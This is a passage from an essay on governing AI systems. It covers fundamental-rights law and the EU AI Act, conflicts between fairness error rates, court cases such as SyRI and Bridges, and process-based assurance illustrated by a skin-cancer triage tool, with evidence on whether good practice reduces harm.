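Product rules set requirements for makers in advance, often with measurable limits. For example, a laboratory can measure the lead in a toy before anyone buys it. The content of a right to privacy or equal treatment becomes clear largely afterwards, when lawyers argue about what happened to a particular person. Human rights law also examines more than the software. When an office refuses someone a benefit, its staff, rules and deadlines all contribute to the decision. The same scoring tool may do little harm in an office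 that checks every flag and a great deal in one that doesn't, so assessing the tool before it is sold cannot establish whether anyone's rights will be violated.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the acceptance of residual risk under Article 9(5) of the AI Act "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". *The European Union’s AI Act*, a book chapter by Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, argues that the Act will probably protect rights less well than it promises, because it leaves critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight.

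*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, by Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, is more optimistic. It mainly argues that rights law already involves balancing. Courts regularly weigh one right against another, and companies have rights too, such as the freedom to conduct a business. The AI Act contains similar compromises. For example, it bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

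Gasiola and colleagues propose two balancing steps. An assessor first weighs the harm a system could do to people's rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against the burden that further regulation would place on providers, deployers and regulators. Numbers can help with both steps, but Gasiola and colleagues reject defining risk as just probability times severity. For example, a system might have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious harm, with a severity of 1,000, and a one in ten chance of causing an annoyance, with a severity of 1. Multiplying gives 0.01 for the harm and 0.1 for the annoyance, so the formula treats the annoyance as a risk ten times as large.

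They prefer to consider severity before probability, and they find this order in the Act. The Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, however rarely the software makes mistakes. It classifies uses such as recruitment as high-risk because of what is at stake for the applicants, and only then lets a provider argue that its system poses no significant risk.

Measuring severity is difficult. Courts sometimes set a monetary value on a violation, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But when the Commission prepared the AI Act, it concluded that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, partly by studying which interests have prevailed in court. Even if a ranking places losing a home above waiting a month for a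 payment, it does not show whether 1,000 late payments are worse than one eviction, and an office choosing between two systems may have to decide that.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the definitions that make their systems look safe. For example, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance of harming someone on any given day and is almost certain to do so within a week. Its provider could make it look safer by reporting only the risk per conversation. Providers can also benefit from ignorance. A provider that finds no harm in 30 cases could report a rate of zero, although by the 3/n rule the true rate could be about 10%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring providers to estimate risk under several definitions.

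This is a good answer to the objection that numbers have no place in decisions about rights. It is a weaker answer to Almada and Petit, who are also concerned with institutions. A judge who balances two interests has heard from the person affected, must give reasons and has no commercial stake in the outcome. A provider balances its own commercial purpose against the rights of strangers, usually before any of them knows about the system. The warning about risk hacking implies that it matters who does the balancing.

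### Equal treatment when groups differ

The right to equal treatment forbids direct discrimination, such as rejecting people because of their race. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good justification. A system that never receives data on race can still discriminate indirectly, such as by using postcodes. Testers therefore compare the system's errors across groups, but several sensible methods of comparison conflict with each other.

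The conflict involves four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who should be flagged.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags all the same.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who should be flagged whom the system misses.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who should be flagged.

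In a group of N people, the system correctly flags N · p · (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the number of people who should not be flagged, N · (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 10% and the other with a base rate of 20%. In both groups, half of the flags are correct (PPV = 0.5) and the system misses 20% of the people it should flag (FNR = 0.2).

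| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who should be flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| People who should not be flagged | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system catches the same share of wrongdoers in each. But an honest member of group B is more than twice as likely as an honest member of group A to be flagged. If the rate of wrongdoing differs between the groups, no system can equalise all three measures unless it never flags an honest person or never catches a wrongdoer.

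The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem about risk scores the year before. Both responded to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The manufacturer replied that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

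An office could lower group B's false positive rate to 8.9% by flagging fewer people in that group. If half of the flags still had to be correct, it would catch only about 71 of the group's 200 wrongdoers instead of 160. Alternatively, it could make the two groups' false positive rates equal by wrongly flagging another 100 people in group A, but this would not help anyone.

One response is to choose the measure that reflects the harm at stake. If a flag means an accusation or a stopped payment, equal false positive rates matter most, because false positives fall on innocent people. If a flag means an invitation to cancer screening, the people the system misses have the most to lose, so false negative rates should be equal. This gives the office a reason to give up one kind of equality for another. This approach is less helpful in child protection, where a false flag can traumatise a family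 and a missed case can leave a child in danger.

The recorded base rates may also be wrong. If inspectors have checked group B twice as often, the records may show twice as much fraud there even if the two groups are equally honest. The developers then know neither the true base rates nor the true error rates, and equalising the recorded error rates could make the system more unfair.

Another option is to change the decision. Unequal false positive rates do much less harm if a flag leads to a phone call about a missing document while payments continue. Better information about each applicant can also reduce both kinds of error at once.

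The office can also decline to use a system, as Amsterdam did when it dropped a welfare fraud model after a pilot. The conflict remains if officials make the selection, because the formula applies to human judgement as well. Random checks avoid it by giving every honest applicant the same chance of selection, but they catch fewer wrongful applications and subject more honest people to investigation. If the office in the earlier example checked 725 applications at random, it would catch about 22 wrongful ones instead of 240, and it would investigate 703 honest people instead of 485.

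### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help select applications for staff to examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The model treated foreign parents unequally even when it gave them a low score, so the breach did not depend on the result.

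More accurate selection would not have prevented the scandal. Even if the model had selected only parents who had made a mistake, demanding a year's benefit back over a missing signature would have been disproportionate. That rule came from officials' strict reading of the law, not from software. The state therefore breached its duties not to discriminate and to act proportionately. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the policy of reclaiming the full benefit, so appealing did not give them an effective remedy.

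### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked files from several public bodies to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The model assigned points to suspicious combinations, such as two people who claimed to live apart while other records suggested a shared address. If a person's points exceeded a threshold and an analyst considered the case worth investigating, the system's operators filed a risk report. Authorities could keep the report for two years without telling the person.

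The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in the words of the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The model, its indicators and the data used in each project were secret, so the judges could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The judges also found it hard to think of any personal data that the law excluded. They did not object to the law's aim, since the state had put social security fraud at €153 million, and they did not hold that risk profiles are always unlawful.

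The state pointed out that analysts checked for false positives by hand. The court considered this insufficient because the final selection was also secret. It was also concerned about discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts and the model might have linked poverty or an immigrant background with fraud. The court did not find that this had happened, only that nobody outside could check whether it had.

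The court found a breach because of the lack of safeguards, regardless of how often SyRI was wrong or whether it worked. The campaigners had argued that the projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove the system's effectiveness beforehand. The rights standard was less demanding here than product quality, since Raji and colleagues would first have asked whether the system worked at all. Having found this breach, the court did not decide whether people had also lacked a fair hearing or an effective remedy. The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, and the court saw no sign of self-learning techniques, although the law allowed them. The court's objections would apply at least as strongly to a neural network that nobody can explain.

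### Facial recognition in South Wales

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras in December 2017 and March 2018. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and almost immediately deleted those that did not match. Bridges, who was not on the list, sued because the police had processed his face at all. He did not claim that the system had mistaken him for anyone.

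The Court of Appeal agreed with him on three points. First, the use of the system was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules gave individual officers too much discretion. The watchlist could include "persons where intelligence is required", which in effect meant anyone of interest to the police, and no rule limited where officers could set up the cameras. Second, the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it assumed that the system respected the right to private life. Third, the force had breached its statutory duty to consider the effects on equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

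Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. That ruling was not an approval of the system, because a measure without an adequate legal basis is unlawful even if it is proportionate.

The evidence on bias shows how hard it can be to measure equal treatment. An officer reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false, including 82% of the alerts for women and 66% of those for men. He attributed many of the women's false alerts to two faces with very generic features. He saw no bias, but the court pointed out that he did not know who had passed the cameras without setting off an alert. If 40,000 women and 60,000 men had passed, the 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men would mean almost equal false positive rates of about 0.2%. With 60,000 women and 40,000 men, an innocent man would have been more than twice as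 likely as an innocent woman to set off an alert. The police could not find out how many women and men had passed, because they had deleted the other faces to protect people's privacy.

The force therefore needed to test the software separately. Its manufacturer would not disclose the training data in detail, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their duty. Nor were they satisfied that two people checked each match before anyone acted on it, since people also make mistakes in identifying strangers. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the court, as in *Osman*, looked at the police's conduct. The equality duty "does not require the impossible", only reasonable steps to find out what the force did not yet know.

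### Assessing the effects on rights in advance

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers that use recruitment software. A covered organisation must describe how it will use the system, who may be affected and how they could be harmed, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 27 does not specify how much expected harm would oblige the organisation to give up the system.

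The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. This Framework Convention requires states to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, to assess risks and to provide effective remedies, including enough information for people to contest a decision. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's rules or take other suitable measures. *Retroactive implementation* argues that the EU cannot meet its obligations under the treaty through the AI Act alone, because product safety law does not suit every problem and because of the treaty's requirements on remedies.

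The Council of Europe has also published an optional method for states to use in such assessments, called HUDERIA. Assessors begin with the context in which an organisation will use the system, and consult the people it may affect. They then judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and give people access to a remedy. Gasiola and colleagues cite the method to support putting severity before probability.

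For the benefits office with 725 flags, the assessors would talk to claimants as well as to the software supplier. They might learn that many claimants have no savings, so even a two-week delay could make someone lose their home. The harm from a stopped payment would then be severe and hard to reverse, and the office could keep paying until an official has decided the case. It would also have to tell people that a system had flagged them, and why, in time for them to object. Under HUDERIA, assessors should return to their findings as circumstances change. The office should repeat the assessment if a flag that used to prompt a phone call begins to stop payments, even if nobody has changed the software.

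## Good development practice and how it is meant to reduce harm

An impact assessment is one of many precautions that developers and deployers take because they cannot guarantee how a system will behave. Engineers call it process-based assurance when their confidence in a product rests on how people make and use it. Restaurant inspectors work similarly. They cannot test every sandwich for bacteria, because the test would destroy the sandwich, so they check the fridge temperature, the cooks' hygiene and the dates on the packets. Most food poisoning comes from lapses in these areas, so a kitchen that controls them will probably make fewer people ill.

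Many failures of AI systems also have causes that a team can check for, such as a vague purpose, skewed data or an untested update, even if the team cannot measure or prove a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. AIST's quality levels are based on the same reasoning.

### Evidence of care and evidence of safety

The obvious objection is that a good process shows only that the developers took care, and careful developers can still produce a faulty system. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) recommends that developers produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, which is more credible because it does not assume that the recommended practices work. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) expresses doubt that anyone can establish a direct link between standards and safety, partly because so much depends on the engineers' skill. It calls standards an "unplanned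 experiment". *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) offers little hope of determining at delivery whether a product is fit for safe use.

Direct evidence also depends on process. A test result for version 3 of a program is useless to a buyer if the company shipped version 4, or if somebody had already used the test data for training. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) therefore calls for rigorous processes to preserve the chain of evidence, and says that testing alone is rarely enough for software that must be highly dependable. Rushby, in *Sufficient Evidence?*, summarises the position on process and testing as "necessary but not sufficient".

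This reply is convincing for the parts of a process that protect evidence, but less so for paperwork that nobody uses. It also does not justify relying on process where measurement is possible. For example, a hospital can and should measure whether a tool misses one cancer in 20.

### A skin-lesion tool, from the idea to the data

Suppose a company wants to build a tool that examines photographs of moles and other skin lesions after a GP has urgently referred a patient for suspected cancer. The tool either discharges the patient from the urgent queue or passes the case to a dermatologist. Skin Analytics in London sells a real tool of this kind, called DERM. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, assessed it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 6% of these urgent referrals in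 the UK turn out to be skin cancer, or about 600 in every 10,000 patients. If the hypothetical tool finds 95% of those 600 cancers and discharges 4,000 of the 10,000 patients, about 30 of the discharged patients will have cancer.

The company should first ask whether to build the tool, to avoid a product that cannot work or that nobody needs. The need looks real, because dermatologists are scarce and most lesions referred urgently are harmless. The task is possible but hard. Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026) reports that none of the ten apps in one study met the accuracy benchmarks. The company may also misjudge the benefit. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients might move from the urgent queue to the non-urgent one, which would save dermatologists little time. A company that has already hired its engineers is also unlikely to decide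 against building the tool.

Next, the company defines the intended use and its limits, which should prevent failures on cases unlike the training data. It might restrict the tool to adults and to photographs that trained staff take through a dermoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens. It might exclude lesions on palms or soles, under nails or behind hair. Such limits make the tool less useful (about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for DERM). They also work only if people follow them, and a nurse in a hurry may still photograph a sole.

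In a hazard analysis, the team looks for potential sources of harm. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, classify hazards partly by how a team can deal with them. The team can measure overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. Discrimination requires social judgement as well as measurement. To guard against a poor choice of model, the team might ask the developer to justify the choice in writing. For the triage tool, doctors, patients and engineers could go through a hospital visit step by step. They might realise that staff could attach a photograph to the wrong patient's record, or that a discharged patient might ignore later changes in a mole. They would enter each hazard in a running list called a risk register. Both of these hazards lie outside the model, which fits the view in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that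 safety belongs to the whole system of people and technology. The analysis misses any hazard that the participants don't think of.

Careful data collection guards against training on a skewed sample of patients or on wrong diagnoses. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends particular care over the origin and representativeness of data when the stakes are high, but advises readers to "accept that errors will occur". The company would record the hospital, the camera, the patient's skin tone and the source of the diagnosis for every photograph. These records may reveal a gap in the data, but they don't fill it. Black and Asian patients account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so even a diligent company will have few examples. Recording the source of a diagnosis doesn't make it correct either. In one trial of DERM,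 a single dermatologist's opinion counted as the correct diagnosis for lesions that had not been biopsied.

### Testing the tool

Separate test data should show whether the tool has merely memorised its examples, provided that all the photographs of any one patient are kept together in either the training data or the test data. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found several pictures of the same lesion in a public collection. A tool trained on one of these pictures would get undeserved credit for recognising another in the test. Test data also cannot reveal problems that arise only in conditions it does not cover. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for Skin Analytics, acknowledge in *Response* emerging evidence that medical AI can perform worse in real use than in studies.

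An average can hide poor performance in a particular group, so the company also breaks down its results by skin tone, age and type of cancer. These results are less certain for small groups. If the test data include 20 cancers on black or brown skin and the tool finds all of them, it could still miss up to 14% of such cancers, at 95% confidence. DERM had missed no cancers in the company's recent data on people with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the data too limited and required a healthcare professional to review these patients' cases.

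In stress tests, engineers make the task harder, for example with blurred pictures, poor light, tattoos or an unfamiliar phone. This can expose weaknesses that ordinary test pictures rarely trigger, but not those that appear only under conditions nobody tries, such as a new sunscreen that leaves a film on the skin.

The tool can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the picture to a dermatologist. This prevents many errors on blurred or unfamiliar pictures, but not the errors the tool makes with high confidence. It can also reject good pictures. Cino and colleagues tried an automatic blur detector, and a setting that removed 83% of the pictures dermatologists had marked as poor also removed 37% of the good ones.

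### Putting the tool to use

At first, a dermatologist would review every discharge before the patient hears of it. The reviewer may notice something the tool overlooked, or know that the mole has recently grown. NICE cites an estimate that such a review could increase the share of cancers found from 95% to about 98%. At that rate, reviewers would catch 18 of the 30 cancers the invented tool misses, and miss the other 12. Reviewing also takes time that the tool is meant to save. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed.

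The company would release the tool in stages, so that failures appear while few people are exposed to them. The tool might first judge pictures in one hospital without affecting anyone's care, and discharge patients only later. Rare failures can easily go unnoticed at this stage. A pilot with 1,000 patients includes about 60 with cancer, and even if the tool finds all 60, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%. NICE allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence, and will then consider routine use. Meanwhile, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool is going live in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East from this autumn.

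Monitoring should catch a decline in performance after release, such as one caused by a new camera or a change in which patients GPs refer. It can miss cancers in discharged patients, because the hospital may never learn of them. When NICE assessed DERM, Skin Analytics had data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had final outcomes that could help show how many cancers a recent version finds. Updates also make monitoring harder. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* that the developers modified DERM partway through an early study of its use in two trusts.

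Some monitoring figures also sound better than they are. According to Stanciuc, the company's data show that when DERM rules out skin cancer, it is right 99.5% of the time. If 6% of patients have cancer, a tool that discharged people at random would be right 94% of the time. The invented tool would be right about 99.3% of the time, even though it misses one cancer in 20.

### When the tool fails

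Suppose a doctor finds a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in a woman whom the tool discharged eight months earlier. Incident response should keep the same failure from harming others. The hospital reports the case, in Britain through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card Scheme, as NICE advises. The company re-examines the photograph, searches for similar ones and helps the hospital call back patients who may be at risk. But none of this will happen unless someone connects the melanoma with the earlier discharge, which a doctor at another hospital may not know about.

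If the tool turns out to be too dangerous, the hospital has to withdraw it. The company and the hospital should agree in advance what would trigger a withdrawal, because people are reluctant to give up a product they have paid for. Withdrawal comes too late for patients the tool has already harmed. It may also be impractical if the hospital has cut the dermatology appointments needed to replace the tool.

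Redress reduces the harm that failures do, but it does not prevent them. The woman needs prompt treatment, an honest explanation and perhaps compensation. The hospital can provide these only if it has kept the photograph, the tool's output and the version number. Redress cannot undo eight months of delay, and it does not help patients who never learn that software assessed them.

### Checks that miss the same cases

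Several of these steps work as layers, so a cancer missed at one step harms a patient only if the other layers miss it too. Suppose the tool and a reviewer each miss one cancer in 100. If their misses are independent, they both miss one cancer in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the misses share a cause, such as a blurred photograph, that defeats both checks. Out of 10,000 cancers, each check misses 100, and 10 of these are the same cancers for both. The other 90 misses of each check overlap only by chance, in 90 × 90/10,000 = 0.81 cases. Together the two checks miss 10.81 cancers, or about one in 925. If p is the share that each check misses and β is the fraction of misses with a shared cause, the share that both miss is

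βp + [(1 − β)p]²

A third check of the same quality would improve this only to about one in 999 if the shared causes defeated it as well. Halving the shared causes would improve it to about one in 1,700 with two checks. Adding a check that fails for different reasons is therefore often better than adding another similar one.

The estimate that NICE cites suggests that the tool and dermatologists miss some of the same skin cancers for shared reasons. In one trial, dermatologists working from photographs found 97% of cancers. If they did equally well on the 5% of cancers that the tool misses, the two together would miss 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15% of all cancers. The estimate is that together they find 98%, which means they would miss 2%, more than 13 times as many. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different studies.

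Cino and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained five types of neural network on public skin images and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If the networks' errors had been unrelated, there would have been between 0 and 3. Six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience then judged 190 of these difficult images and 80 that all the networks had got right. They were correct on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. Poor image quality explains part of the difference. The gap between difficult and ordinary images is probably smaller, because the comparison group included only images that every network had got right.

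A second AI system can also share the first one's mistakes. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) showed a melanoma on an ear to two leading general models from different companies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both identified it as a harmless growth and cleared the patient to go home. A specialised network with a 2015 design recognised the melanoma. Across all 200 lesions in the test, it diagnosed 62% correctly, compared with 42% for each general model. The melanoma case illustrates why a second check should differ in kind from the first, though a single case doesn't show how often the general models err together.

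### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees the tool's result may also repeat its mistakes. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and disregard evidence against them is called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A reviewer of the triage tool could easily approve a wrong discharge, because the pictures are already labelled harmless and only about one in 130 shows a cancer.

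*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the effect in practice could be quite different.

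Dermatologists may defer to AI less than some other clinicians do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group consisting mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and mostly trusted their own judgement. DERM's reviewers did not simply approve its proposed discharges either, and overturned nearly half of them. When dermatologists and AI make the same mistake, difficult pictures may therefore be a more important cause than deference.

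However, frequent disagreement does not make a reviewer effective. Someone who overturned 45% of discharges at random would catch 45% of the missed cancers, not far below the 60% implied by the estimate that NICE cites.

Hospitals can reduce automation bias by having reviewers record their own opinion before they see the tool's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this, as well as training exercises with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also reports an experiment in which explanations of the AI's output did not fully prevent the harm from a biased model. Forming an independent opinion takes longer than approving the tool's, and hospitals often buy triage tools because staff are short of time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that people rely too much on AI especially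 under such time pressure. An independent opinion also does not help if a photograph is too blurred for anyone to judge, in which case the reviewer needs a new photograph or has to see the patient.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument for why these precautions and test results justify using the tool. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes three components. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

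The case begins with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses the claim that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. For the triage tool, this claim might be that patients at two named hospitals face no unacceptable risk of a missed cancer when staff use version 1 on eligible lesions and a dermatologist reviews every discharge. The context defines the claim's terms, including which lesions are eligible and which cameras are approved. It might define the risk as acceptable if the new service finds at least 97% of cancers, as the hospitals' dermatologists now do from photographs alone.

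The company then divides the top claim into sub-claims that it can support separately. It also records the doubts, called defeaters, about each sub-claim. The table shows part of such a case, with invented evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the tool only on eligible lesions | Audit of 500 photographs | The audit covered only one of the hospitals |
| Tool and reviewer together find at least 97% of cancers | They found 1,960 of 2,000 cancers in a test | Reviewers knew it was a test and may have been more careful than usual |
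| This also holds for patients with black or brown skin | They found all 20 such cancers in the test | Too few cases, so these patients see a dermatologist in person for now |
| The hospitals will notice a decline and stop using the tool | Monthly checks against cancer records, and a rehearsed shutdown | Some cancers appear in the records only after months |

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making each step of the argument deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. This helps to expose gaps. For example, all four sub-claims could be true while a patient dies of a melanoma on her back, because the GP referred her for a mole on her arm and nobody photographed anything else. A dermatologist who saw her in person might have examined her whole body. To close this gap, the company has to narrow the top claim to the lesions in the photographs,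 or add a sub-claim about the rest of the skin and find evidence for it.

Doubts are useful only if people take them seriously. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments often undermine the evaluation of assurance cases, and that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence. It proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how seriously it could weaken the argument. One card for the triage tool might state that reviewers could miss the same cancers as the tool, cite Cino and colleagues' results and list the potential effect on the argument as severe. If the company dismisses this doubt, it has to record why so that an outsider can check the reasoning.

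Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional safety cases of aviation and nuclear engineering do not fit modern AI well. Those safety cases rely on precise specifications and on designs that stay fixed after certification, whereas developers discover much of what a general model can do only after training it. The triage tool fits the traditional pattern better than a chatbot does, provided its algorithm stays fixed, as DERM's does between updates. If the company built the tool on another firm's general model, that firm might change the model without notice, and the results for the 1,960 cancers in the table would then come from a version no longer in use.

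Lee and colleagues also note that many AI safety cases rely on comparison with an existing system that nobody formally certified. The triage tool's case does the same. If the dermatologists' present service misses too many cancers, a tool that merely matches it will also miss too many.

An assurance case therefore needs regular updates. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes projects in which monitoring results can lead to new evidence and another safety evaluation. It also cites a safety case for a car system that includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. For the triage tool, a new camera or a rise in missed cancers would require a review of the sub-claims it affects.

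The company that writes the case also wants to sell the tool, so independent experts should review the case. The National Research Council suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. If the company spends £300,000 on the case, a review should cost no more than £30,000, which several hospitals could share.

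## Evidence that good practice reduces harm

A development practice reduces harm if fewer people come to harm with it than would have without it. Researchers could measure this with a randomised experiment, but serious harms are rare, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose a tool seriously harms one user in 10,000, and a new kind of safety review would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each group used a different team's product, the difference could also arise because one team had better engineers. The researchers would therefore need many teams building similar products, and some of those teams would have to agree to go without the review.

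Counts of reported harms can also mislead. If one hospital checks its discharged patients against cancer records and another does not, the first will probably report more missed cancers even if it misses fewer. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it is developers' accounts of their own work.

### What developers report

In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) surveyed 313 people in machine learning teams about 29 recommended practices, such as checking that data are complete and monitoring a model after release. Respondents also judged how quickly their team could experiment, how good its software was, how well its specialists worked together, and how easily it could trace a model's output back to the data and settings behind it. The practices a team followed predicted these judgements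 fairly well, accounting in the simplest statistical models for 44% to 71% of the variation in answers that the researchers had set aside for testing.

This is weak evidence about harm. The same person reported both the practices and their effects, in a questionnaire that took about seven minutes, and someone proud of their team may rate it highly on everything. None of the four effects concerned people outside the team. The practice that most obviously protects such people, enforcing fairness and privacy, ranked 21st out of 29 in adoption, while expressing the training objective as an easily measured number ranked first. The researchers did not link enforcing fairness and privacy to any of the four effects.

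In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. They found that these practices changed between 2019 and 2025. In the early studies, companies usually tested for fairness because one committed employee took the initiative or because of bad publicity. Since 2023, many studies have described established procedures and specialist jobs, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

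The review also finds that checks last longer when they are part of steps a team has to take anyway, such as the review before a launch. Employees often get a budget for this work by pointing to existing or expected laws, or to customers who have asked for an explanation of the system's results. It also helps if somebody is clearly responsible for the work and has the authority to act on a concern.

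The studies report obstacles just as consistently. More than 120 report that even the people assigned to this work often lack the necessary expertise, and more than 120 report that companies give it too little priority. More than 100 describe guidance that is too abstract for daily use. One study found developers who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A survey that asked only whether developers tested for fairness would have counted them as doing so.

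The review cannot show whether any of this work reduced harm. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. Deng and colleagues selected studies of practitioners, so they would have left out a study that only compared the number of injuries with and without a given practice. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, not the generative models behind chatbots. Deng and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into cataloguing familiar problems and more into testing practices inside organisations.

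### Recalls of medical devices

There is something closer to outcome data in medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind the devices it authorises and a record of their recalls. Most AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing product, but not always a test on patients. Researchers can therefore compare devices whose makers ran a clinical study with those whose makers did not.

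*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, which suggests that some of the faults could have been found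 before sale.

However, devices with and without studies may differ in other ways. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but 2.1% of software-only products. If 90% of the devices with a study were software-only, compared with half of the others, the expected recall rates would be 3.1% for devices with a study and 7.1% for those without. That is close to the observed gap, even assuming the studies had no effect.

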